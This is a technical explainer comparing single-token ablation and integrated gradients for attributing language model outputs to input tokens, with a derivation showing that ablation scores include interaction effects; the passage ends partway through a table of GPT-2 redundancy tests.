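# Token interactions in language models: what black-box ablation and integrated gradients can show

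## Scoring tokens by removal and by gradients

A token attribution method scores each token, or piece of the input text, by how much it contributed to a language model's output. Developers use the scores to debug prompts, and auditors use them to check things like whether a model's legal advice changes with the name of the person in the case. Two common methods are single-token ablation and integrated gradients (IG). Single-token ablation, also known as leave-one-out or occlusion, removes one token and measures the change in the output. IG uses derivatives to measure how steeply the output responds to each token, averaged over many points between an empty input and the real one. A common view is that ablation misses effects that depend on several tokens together, while IG reveals them.

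### Tokens, embeddings and the number to explain

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "sp" and "ending". The model's first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and every later layer does arithmetic on those numbers. Because an embedding is made of numbers, we can take derivatives with respect to it, which would be meaningless for the word itself.

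At the other end the model computes one number for every entry $v$ in its vocabulary, the logit $\ell_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

An attribution method needs a single number to explain; call it $F(x)$ for an input $x$. For a one-word answer the logit or the probability of that word will do. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use the logit of the first answer token even where the answer runs on. For a longer response, the usual course is to hold the response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ fixed and compute how probable it is, given the prompt:

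$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target, as does the open-source library Captum (Miglani and colleagues). *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides the sum by the length of the response. The choice of scale also affects the scores. If there are only two possible answers and the logit of one stays at 0, raising the other's logit from 0 to 2 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10.

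### Levels of access

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware has full access to its weights, activations, gradients and the logits of the whole vocabulary. A customer who uses a model through a vendor's API has black-box access, meaning they can only send text and receive text back, sometimes with probabilities.

The available probabilities are often incomplete. OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of at most five alternatives at each position. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Even where the option works, it covers the tokens the model has just generated, whereas ablation requires the probability of the original response under an altered prompt. If the altered prompt leads to another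 answer, the original token may be missing from the list. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fills such gaps with a log-probability of zero. Taken literally, this gives the missing token a probability of one, so a removal that sharply lowers the original token's probability can look harmless or even helpful.

When only the model's text is available, the analyst has to turn answers into numbers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the new answer with the original by the similarity of their embeddings, or by a second model's estimate of whether one answer entails the other. They found that some of these scores produce explanations that closely resemble the ones from log-probabilities, though this depends on the model and the task.

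The other difficulty is that the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore sample many answers to both the original prompt and the altered one, then test whether answers differ more between the two prompts than they do for the original prompt alone. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which a single pair of answers could not have shown.

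IG needs full access to the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) lists gradients among the things that proprietary APIs do not expose. A customer also cannot estimate the gradients by making tiny changes to the input and watching the output. IG evaluates the model at embeddings that lie between those of real tokens, and an interface that accepts only text cannot receive them. Rauba and colleagues point out that the smallest available change is to swap a token for a neighbouring one.

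### Single-token ablation

Write $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input with token $i$ removed and everything else left in place. The ablation score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means that the output falls when the token goes. The formula leaves open what "removed" means, and there are several conventions.

The simplest way to remove a token is to delete it, but this shortens the text and shifts every later token by one place. Replacing it with a mask or padding token keeps the length the same. Mask tokens suit models that were trained with them, but they are unfamiliar input for other models. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the sentence natural. In their example prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, "Seattle" can replace the city and "doctor" the job. Blanking out only "Palm" would leave a Florida city that does not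 exist, and the score would partly reflect the model's response to that oddity.

One can also resample, averaging over many replacements for the removed token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the model's probability for it given the words on both sides. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability when the token's identity is unknown.

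These conventions measure different effects. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" measures the effect of naming one city rather than another, while replacing it with a blank measures the effect of naming a city at all. An ablation score therefore means little without the removal rule used to produce it.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a flaw in plain gradients. The gradient of $F$ with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives the input no credit, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

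The remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and to collect gradients all the way from there to the real input. For token $i$, with embedding $x_i$ and baseline embedding $x'_i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, every token moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and at each value of $\alpha$ all tokens have covered the same fraction of their paths. The integral averages the gradient over this path. The dot product multiplies that average by the distance moved in each coordinate and adds the results into one score for the token. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, which gives a score of 1, equal to the change in the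 output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} F\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

IG scores have a property that ablation scores in general lack, completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This holds because, over a very short stretch of the path, the change in $F$ is the sum of slope times distance over all coordinates. Adding up the stretches gives the total change from baseline to input, and IG groups the same terms by token. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as valuable because it gives a meaning to the size and sign of each score. For example, a token with a score of 0.4 accounts for 0.4 units of the change.

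Several proofs identify IG as the only method that satisfies completeness and certain other axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore do not establish that a straight line through embedding space is the right path for language.

The weak point of integrated gradients in practice is the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. They concede that no valid text corresponds to this input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Most points along the path from the baseline to the real input also match no text in the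 model's training data, so integrated gradients, like ablation, can rely on unnatural inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient score with a version integrated from a zero baseline. In its example, the integrated version gave disproportionate weight to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. One example cannot show how often this happens.

### A worked example

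In this example, a model scores the sentiment of the two-token text "not good", and positive scores indicate praise. Padding is both the baseline and the replacement for a removed token. All the numbers here are invented.

| Input | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| padding, padding | 0 |
| "not", padding | −0.5 |
| padding, "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1 |

Ablation needs three of these values. The full input scores −1. The score is 2 without "not", so "not" receives −1 − 2 = −3. The score is −0.5 without "good", so "good" receives −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5.

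IG also needs to know how the model behaves between these inputs. Let $a$ be the fraction of the way that the first position has moved from padding to "not", and $b$ the same for "good". A function that fits the table is

$$F(a, b) = -0.5a + 2b - 2.5ab$$

On the straight path, $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The slope for "not" is $-0.5 - 2.5b$, which goes from −0.5 at the baseline to −3 at the full text and averages −1.75. The slope for "good" is $2 - 2.5a$, which goes from 2 to −0.5 and averages 0.75.

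| Token | Ablation | IG |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −3 | −1.75 |
| "good" | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sum | −3.5 | −1 |

The IG scores add up to −1, the full change from the baseline, while the sum of the ablation scores overshoots it by a wide margin. The two methods also give "good" opposite signs. Its ablation score is negative because the word slightly lowers the model's output when "not" is present, and its IG score is positive because the word raises the output on average along the path. With 50 steps in place of the exact integral, the IG scores are −1.775 for "not" and 0.725 for "good", and their sum is off by 5 per cent.

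### What each method costs

For $n$ tokens, ablation takes $n + 1$ forward passes, one for the full input and one for each removal. (A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.) IG with $m$ steps takes $m$ forward passes and $m$ backward passes, each of which runs in the opposite direction and computes the gradients for all tokens at once. The number of steps does not automatically grow with the length of the text. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the scores add up to approximately the total required by completeness, and adding steps if they do not.

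Which method takes less compute depends on the length of the input. Ablation needs 21 forward passes for a 20-token question, fewer than almost any run of IG. For a 5,000-token document it needs 5,001, and IG with 300 steps takes far less compute. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls leave-one-out computationally prohibitive, which is fair for long inputs but overstated for short ones.

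Ablation takes many times more computation when the analyst has access only to the model's text. If an analyst tries five replacements for each of 100 tokens and samples 20 answers for each replacement, the model has to write 10,000 answers, in addition to those for the original prompt. IG can also take more computation if the analyst runs it separately for each output token. Dong and colleagues run it this way and combine the scores, but they reduce the computation by sampling five output positions instead of using all of them.

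### The claim about joint effects

The common view from the opening can be set out as an argument in three steps:

1. Removing one token at a time cannot capture joint effects, meaning changes in the output that tokens produce only in combination.
2. IG moves all tokens together from the baseline to the input, and so reveals joint effects.
3. Black-box methods, which cannot use gradients, are therefore limited to separate effects.

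The published statements are more cautious. Miglani and colleagues write that ablation scores "may not fully capture the impacts of feature interactions", because ablation removes features individually. The Bau Lab notes describe two tokens that matter together but not separately, and warn that linear attribution methods will underestimate them. The notes list this as a limitation of attribution in general, not of ablation in particular. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, did not make the claim in the second step. They write in their conclusion that they "have not addressed the interactions between the input features".

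The final step would not follow even if the other two were true, because single-token ablation is only one black-box method. An analyst with black-box access can also remove several tokens at once. Captum's methods that work without model weights include LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and Shapley value sampling, which adds tokens to the baseline one at a time in random orders. An article on AIhub describes SPEX, which masks different parts of the input to find influential interactions.

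## What an interaction between tokens is

Two inputs interact when their joint effect on an output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, consider the term unfortunate in some ways because it suggests a biological process in which two causes reinforce or oppose each other, and such a difference need not mean that. Similarly, an interaction between two tokens in a language model describes the model's outputs, and many different mechanisms inside the model could produce it.

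### Two tokens

Let $x_T$ be the input with the tokens in the set $T$ in place and all the others at the baseline. The main effect of token 1 is $F(x_{\{1\}}) - F(x')$, the change it produces alone. The interaction effect of tokens 1 and 2 is what remains of their joint change after we subtract both main effects:

$$J(\{1,2\}) = F(x_{\{1,2\}}) - F(x_{\{1\}}) - F(x_{\{2\}}) + F(x')$$

Computing this formula requires four runs of the model. In the "not good" example above, the sentiment score was 0 for padding alone, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1 for both words. The main effects are therefore −0.5 and 2, and the interaction is −1 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −2.5. The two main effects and the interaction add up to −1, the total change from the baseline.

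The interaction also measures how much one token changes the effect of the other. "Good" raises the score by 2 on its own but lowers it by 0.5 next to "not", a difference of −2.5. The difference is the same for "not", which lowers the score by 0.5 on its own and by 3 next to "good".

### Larger sets

For a set $S$ of any size, the interaction effect is

$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} F(x_T)$$

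where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The sum runs over all subsets of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself, and the sign alternates with the size of the subset. Jiang (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, gives an equivalent rule that is easier to picture: take the change that the whole set produces and subtract the main effects and interactions of all its smaller subsets. In game theory this quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, the surplus of a coalition that none of its sub-coalitions can account for. Mathematicians know the formula as the Möbius transform.

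If we add up $J(S)$ over all non-empty sets, counting main effects as sets of one, we get the full output change:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} J(S)$$

Three or more tokens can interact even if no two of them do. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, imagine a model that recognises study rooms. Its score is 3 if the scene contains a book, plus 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp. The book has a main effect of 3, the three objects together have an interaction of 2, and every pairwise interaction is zero.

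The number of model runs doubles with each added token. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) uses 64 masked versions of a six-token sentence. A 20-token sentence would need more than a million. Noise grows too, because $J(S)$ combines $2^{|S|}$ outputs. If each output carries an independent error of the same typical size, the error in $J(S)$ is twice that size for a pair and 32 times that size for ten tokens. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that high-order interactions are particularly sensitive to noise.

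### AND, OR and XOR

Three small functions will serve as test cases for the attribution methods. Each takes two inputs, one per token, that are 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is at the baseline.

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ |
| Output with neither token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
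| Main effect of each token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction $J$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |

An idiom is a natural example of an AND interaction. If a model scores whether a text reports a death, "kicked" and "bucket" have little effect on the score separately, but "kicked the bucket" raises it.

OR describes redundant evidence. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) gives the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the result, because the remaining French words are sufficient. If there are two French words and either is sufficient, each has a main effect of 1, but together they raise the output by only 1, so an interaction of −1 corrects the double count.

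XOR could arise in a model that scores how critical a review is. "Not" and "bad" each add 1 to the score, but "not bad" is mild praise, so an interaction of −2 cancels both main effects. Real models show this pattern less neatly. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) tested the sentence "this movie was not bad" on DistilBERT, a small transformer, which classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence. Using a method based on second derivatives, they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The sign is positive because their score measures praise, and reversing a score reverses the sign of every interaction.

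A positive interaction is usually a synergy, and a negative one between interchangeable tokens is usually a redundancy, but only if the tokens raise the output. Janizek and colleagues also found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively. Each adjective lowers the score, but the second lowers it by less than it would alone, so the adjectives are redundant despite the positive sign.

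Redundancy among more than two tokens also makes the list of interactions very long. For an OR of three tokens, the main effects are 1, the pairwise interactions are −1 and the three-way interaction is +1. With ten interchangeable French words, all 1,023 non-empty subsets have an effect of 1 or −1, although the rule is just "at least one French word".

One remedy is to count OR patterns separately. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* points out that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if we swap the present and absent states. The French score, for example, disappears only when all ten words are absent, so a single OR interaction can replace the 1,023 effects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) splits the model's output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of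 the absolute interaction effects. With this kind of split, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions. The drawback is that the split depends on a preference for few interactions as well as on the model's outputs, whereas $J(S)$ needs no such preference.

### Synergy functions for continuous inputs

So far each token has been either present or at the baseline. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at points in between, so comparing it with ablation requires a definition of interaction that covers those points. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) keep the formula for $J(S)$ but let the input $x$ vary. They call the resulting function of $x$ the synergy function of $S$, whether its values are positive or negative.

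Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. At the baseline the output is $a$. Varying only $x_1$ changes the output by $bx_1^2$, and varying only $x_2$ changes it by $c\sin x_2$. These changes are the main effects. Subtracting them and the constant leaves $dx_1x_2^2$, the synergy function of the pair. It depends on both inputs and no others, and it is zero whenever either input is at its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call any function with these two properties a pure interaction.

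They prove that this is the only way to assign an interaction to every set of inputs under four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** all main effects and interactions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- **Null feature:** a set has no interaction if the function ignores one of its members.
- **Linearity of zero-valued functions:** if a set has no interaction in one function, adding that function to another leaves the set's interaction in the other unchanged.
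- **Baseline test:** a set has no interaction if varying its members has no effect while all other inputs are at the baseline.

These assumptions determine how much of an interaction each set of tokens receives. For a pure interaction of tokens 1 and 2, the function is zero whenever either token is at its baseline, so by the baseline test, no set that lacks one of them can receive any of the interaction. A larger set, such as tokens 1, 2 and 3, contains a token that doesn't affect the function, so it receives nothing by the null-feature assumption. Only the pair is left, so by completeness it receives the full amount. Linearity extends the result to any function, because every function is a sum of pure interactions.

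The proof takes the baseline as given and requires a score for every set of tokens, up to all $n$ at once. A method that reports only single tokens or pairs has to distribute the larger interactions among those scores, and methods differ in how they do this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also concede that some models may have no input that represents the absence of a feature, and that this kind of explanation may not suit those models.

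### Interactions as Taylor terms

A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the distances from a starting point. With the baseline as the starting point, a typical term for two inputs is $c\,(x_1-x'_1)^p(x_2-x'_2)^q$, where the constant $c$ comes from the derivatives of $F$ at the baseline. Deng and colleagues group the terms by which inputs appear in them, regardless of the powers, and prove that $J(S)$ is the sum of all terms that contain every input in $S$ and no others.

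This is because a term becomes zero when any of its inputs is set to its baseline value. $F(x_T)$ therefore contains only terms whose inputs all belong to $T$, and the alternating sum in $J(S)$ removes the terms that involve only some of the inputs in $S$. For example, if $F = 2x_1 + x_1x_2 + 3x_1^2x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the two terms that involve both inputs add up to 1 + 3 = 4. The four runs give $F(0,0) = 0$, $F(1,0) = 2$, $F(0,1) = 0$ and $F(1,1) = 6$, so the alternating sum is also 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4.

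The same reasoning applies to a token whose embedding has hundreds of coordinates if we treat the embedding as a block. A term involves a token if it contains at least one of that token's coordinates.

This result shows that interactions can be measured without gradients. $J(S)$ collects derivatives of every order, but $2^{|S|}$ ordinary outputs give the same number. An analyst with black-box access can measure it if the interface accepts the baseline, for example a neutral replacement word, and the answers can be turned into numbers. For two tokens, the four runs don't show how the function behaves between the baseline and the input. For example, $4x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2 + 3x_1^2x_2$ have the same interaction at (1, 1), but IG divides it differently between the tokens.

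The Taylor form applies to fewer functions than $J(S)$ itself. Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so Deng and colleagues substitute a smooth approximation. Even for smooth functions, the series may not converge far from the baseline. For instance, the series for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ around zero diverges once $z$ exceeds $\pi$. The formula with alternating signs requires neither derivatives nor a convergent series.

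### Dependence on the scale

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 at the baseline. Either of two tokens alone triples this to 0.3, and both together triple it twice, to 0.9. Whether the tokens interact depends on how we measure the output:

| Scale | Interaction $J$ |
|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Log-probability, $\ln p$ | ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 − ln 0.3 + ln 0.1 = 0 |
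| Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1.69 |

The log-probabilities show no interaction because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The softmax can also make two tokens look redundant. In the earlier case of two possible answers, suppose that each token adds 2 to the logit that starts at 0. The logits show no interaction, but the interaction in probability is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

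If each token has an effect alone, there must be an interaction on the probability scale, the log-probability scale or both. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the equivalent rule for additive and multiplicative effects in epidemiology. Berrington de González and Cox give a real case in which the interaction has opposite signs on the two scales. In a study of smoking, asbestos and lung cancer, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, workers with heavy asbestos exposure had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times the risk. Adding the separate effects predicts 30.9, while multiplying them predicts about 221. The observed risk is higher than the additive prediction, though not significantly so, and far lower than the multiplicative one.

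An interaction is removable if some change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs makes it disappear. Such a change cannot remove an interaction in which a factor reverses its effect, as "good" does when "not" precedes it, because it cannot turn a rise into a fall. It also cannot remove the interactions in AND, OR and XOR, because these functions output only 0 and 1, so the new scale multiplies every interaction by the same positive number. The choice of scale matters most for graded effects, such as two words that each make an answer somewhat more likely. For these, the claim that two tokens interact is incomplete unless it specifies whether the output is measured in probabilities, log-probabilities or logits.

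### Dependence on the baseline

In the "not good" example, we replaced both words with padding. Suppose we instead replace "good" with "bad" and still replace "not" with padding. Suppose also that the model scores "bad" at −2 and "not bad" at 1, which are again invented numbers.

| | Padding replaces "good" | "Bad" replaces "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of "not" | −0.5 | 3 |
| Main effect of "good" | 2 | 4 |
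| Interaction | −2.5 | −6 |
| Total change | −1 | 1 |

Both columns use the same model and input. With "bad" as the baseline, "not" has a positive main effect because adding it alone turns "bad" into "not bad". The first column shows why "not good" scored lower than an empty text, and the second shows why it scored higher than "bad".

$J$ can also be zero at one input and nonzero at another. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) defines interaction for a function as a whole, saying that a function has an interaction if it cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out one of the inputs. By this definition, ReLU$(x_1+x_2)$ has an interaction. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so $J$ is zero. At the input (1, −1), they are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so $J$ is −1. A zero from four runs therefore does not show that the two tokens never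 interact.

MacLeod and colleagues avoid a single baseline by averaging over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. For the product $F(x,y) = xy$ at the input $(x_0, y_0)$, their interaction works out as

$$(x_0 - \mathbb{E}[X])(y_0 - \mathbb{E}[Y]) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution and Cov the covariance, a measure of how far the two inputs tend to vary together. This removes the need to pick one replacement, but the result now depends on the distribution.

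### Correlation, attention and distance

Correlation between words is a property of a collection of texts, while an interaction is a property of a model at a particular input. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) uses, as one measure of correlation, how likely one token is to directly follow another. Correlations in the training data influence which interactions a model learns, but the two can differ. A model that gives every word a fixed score and adds the scores has no interactions, even between words as correlated as "Hong" and "Kong". Janizek and colleagues caution that interactions are causal with respect to the model and not necessarily with respect to the process that generated the data.

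A transformer uses attention to pass information between positions in the text, with weights that determine how much each position receives from the others. A large weight does not imply an interaction, since the information passed on may simply add to the output. Two tokens can also interact without attending to each other, because the last position can receive information from both and a later layer can combine it.

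Interaction is also distinct from distance. The words in "not good" are adjacent and interact strongly. In a long medical file, the patient's name may appear only on the first page, and a question at the end may ask for it. If the analyst keeps the question unchanged in every run and varies only the file, the name can have a large main effect without interacting with any other token in the file. If the analyst also removes words from the question, the same dependence may appear as an interaction between the question and the name.

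## What removing one token at a time shows

Deng and colleagues prove that a token's ablation score is its main effect plus the full effect of every interaction it belongs to. Removing one token at a time therefore does capture joint effects, contrary to the premise behind the common view of ablation and IG. But the score is only a sum, so ablation cannot separate these effects.

### Why ablation scores include interactions

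The result follows from the division of the output into main effects and interactions. For the full input,

$$F(x) = F(x') + \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} J(S)$$

The same formula holds for the input without token $i$, except that only sets without $i$ contribute:

$$F(x_{\setminus i}) = F(x') + \sum_{S \neq \emptyset,\; i \notin S} J(S)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the sets that contain $i$:

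$$A_i = \sum_{S \ni i} J(S)$$

Of these sets, $\{i\}$ gives the token's main effect and the others give its interactions. In the "not good" example, the interaction was −2.5, so "not" scores −0.5 − 2.5 = −3 and "good" scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. These match the values we found earlier by removing each word.

Deng and colleagues, who call the method Occlusion-1, derive the result from a Taylor expansion, in which setting a token to its baseline removes exactly the terms that involve it. The subtraction above needs no derivatives, so the theorem also applies to ReLU networks and to models available only through an API.

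The removal rule must be consistent. If an analyst measures interactions by replacing tokens with padding but computes ablation scores by deleting them, the two sets of numbers come from different comparisons and may not match.

Deng and colleagues also checked the formula on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rebuilt the ablation scores from first- and second-order Taylor terms alone, and these differed from the measured scores by 2.46 per cent on average. Their baseline was a copy of the image with random noise added, which may have kept the higher-order terms small, so the test does not show how large those terms are when padding replaces a word.

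### Scores for the study room and the test functions

In the study-room function, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the output is 5 when all three objects are present.

| Object removed | Remaining output | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0 | 5 |
| Desk | 3 | 2 |
| Lamp | 3 | 2 |

The scores add up to 9, although the output rises by only 5 from the empty scene. The book's score is its main effect of 3 plus the three-way interaction of 2. The desk and the lamp each receive the same 2, so ablation counts the interaction three times.

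Deng and colleagues propose complete allocation as one principle for a faithful attribution method. Under this principle, the shares of an interaction assigned to its members should add up to the whole interaction. Ablation violates this principle. The Shapley value satisfies it by dividing each interaction equally among its members, which gives the book 3⅔ and the other two objects ⅔ each.

Whether the repeated counting is a fault depends on what the scores are for. If someone wants to know how far the output would fall without the desk, 2 is correct. It is wrong only as the desk's share of the 5 points, because the shares would add up to more than 5. Deng and colleagues caution that meeting their principles does not make a method ideal, and that the right choice depends on the task.

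The three test functions show what the theorem implies for different kinds of interaction:

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing either token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation score of each token | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Main effect plus interaction | 0 + 1 | 1 − 1 | 1 − 2 |
| Sum of the two scores | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total change from the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |

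AND is the clearest counterexample to the premise. Neither token has any effect alone, yet ablation gives both a score of 1, just as removing either "kicked" or "bucket" would destroy the idiom. But the scores do not show that the effect is joint, because the function $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, also gives each token a score of 1.

For XOR, both scores are negative, although each token raises the output when it is alone. The negative scores are correct for the full text, where removing either token raises the output. Similarly, with the model that scores how critical a review is, removing either word from "not bad" raises the score. For OR, both scores are zero, although the two tokens together raise the output by 1.

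### A check for interactions

Comparing the sum of the ablation scores with the total change can reveal that some tokens interact. When we add up the scores of all tokens, each $J(S)$ appears $|S|$ times, whereas the total change contains it once. The difference, or excess, is

$$\sum_i A_i - \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} (|S|-1)\,J(S)$$

This formula follows directly from the theorem. Main effects drop out because $|S|-1$ is zero for a single token. In the study room, the excess is 9 − 5 = 4, which is twice the three-way interaction. For "not good", it is −3.5 + 1 = −2.5, which equals the interaction.

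The check takes one more run than ablation, to measure the output at the baseline. If the excess is not zero, at least one set of tokens interacts for the chosen scale and baseline. IG scores can't be used for this check, because they add up to the total change whether or not any tokens interact.

Like the interactions, the excess depends on the scale. For two tokens, it equals their interaction. In the earlier example, where each token triples the answer's probability, the excess is therefore 0.4 in probabilities and zero in log-probabilities.

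An excess of 4 could come from a pairwise interaction of 4, a three-way interaction of 2 or a five-way interaction of 1. An excess of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel. Suppose a text contains a two-word idiom and two interchangeable words, and the model's output is the sum of an AND over the idiom's words and an OR over the interchangeable words. The ablation scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to the total change of 2. The excess is zero because the idiom contributes +1 and the interchangeable words contribute −1.

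Random variation in the output is another obstacle. If the input has 100 tokens and every output has an independent error of the same typical size, the error in the excess is about 100 times that size. Most of this error comes from the output for the full input, which the formula multiplies by 99. Measuring that output more precisely, for example by sampling more answers, would remove most of the error.

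To find out which tokens interact, an analyst could subtract each token's main effect from its score, which leaves the sum of its interactions. This requires more than single-token ablation, because measuring a token's main effect means removing all the other tokens.

### Redundant tokens

Single-token ablation is least informative when several tokens can stand in for one another. Suppose $k$ tokens carry the same information and any one of them is enough for the model's answer. The answer changes only when all $k$ are removed, so ablating them one at a time gives each a score of zero, the same score as a token the model ignores.

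When two tokens are interchangeable, ablation counts the full interaction of −1 in each token's score, where it cancels the main effect of 1. The scores add up to 0 while the output changes by 1, so the excess is −1. An analyst who calculates the excess will know that something is missing from the scores, but not which tokens are responsible.

Replacing one token at a time could mislead an audit for bias. If a legal prompt names the defendant three times, replacing one mention leaves the other two in place. The name may then score close to zero at every position even if the model's advice depends on it. Long documents often repeat important facts, so they are prone to the same problem.

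The softmax can also create partial redundancy. In the earlier case of two tokens that each add 2 to a logit, the two together raise the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.98. Removing either one lowers it only to 0.88, so each token scores 0.10, and the two scores add up to less than half of the 0.48 change. On the logit scale, each token scores 2, and the scores add up to the full change of 4. An analyst who can read logits can avoid this kind of redundancy, but not the kind in OR, where the second token adds nothing on any scale.

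### Redundancy tests on GPT-2

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested attribution methods on prompts with repeated information. Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They divided each prompt into units, such as the system instruction, the retrieved passages and the question, and scored whole units instead of tokens. They then duplicated, paraphrased, reordered or overlapped parts of the prompt. They compared scores only where the model's output stayed the same, so a change in the answer could not explain a change in the scores.

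They compared leave-one-out with attention weights and with their own method, RISE. RISE measures how much information a unit provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides, and divides by the total over all units. For one prompt, which they present as representative, leave-one-out and a lightweight version of RISE gave very different results:

| Unit | Leave-one-out | RISE-Lite |
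|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Passage 1 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Passage 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Passage 3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Question | 0.92 | about 0 |

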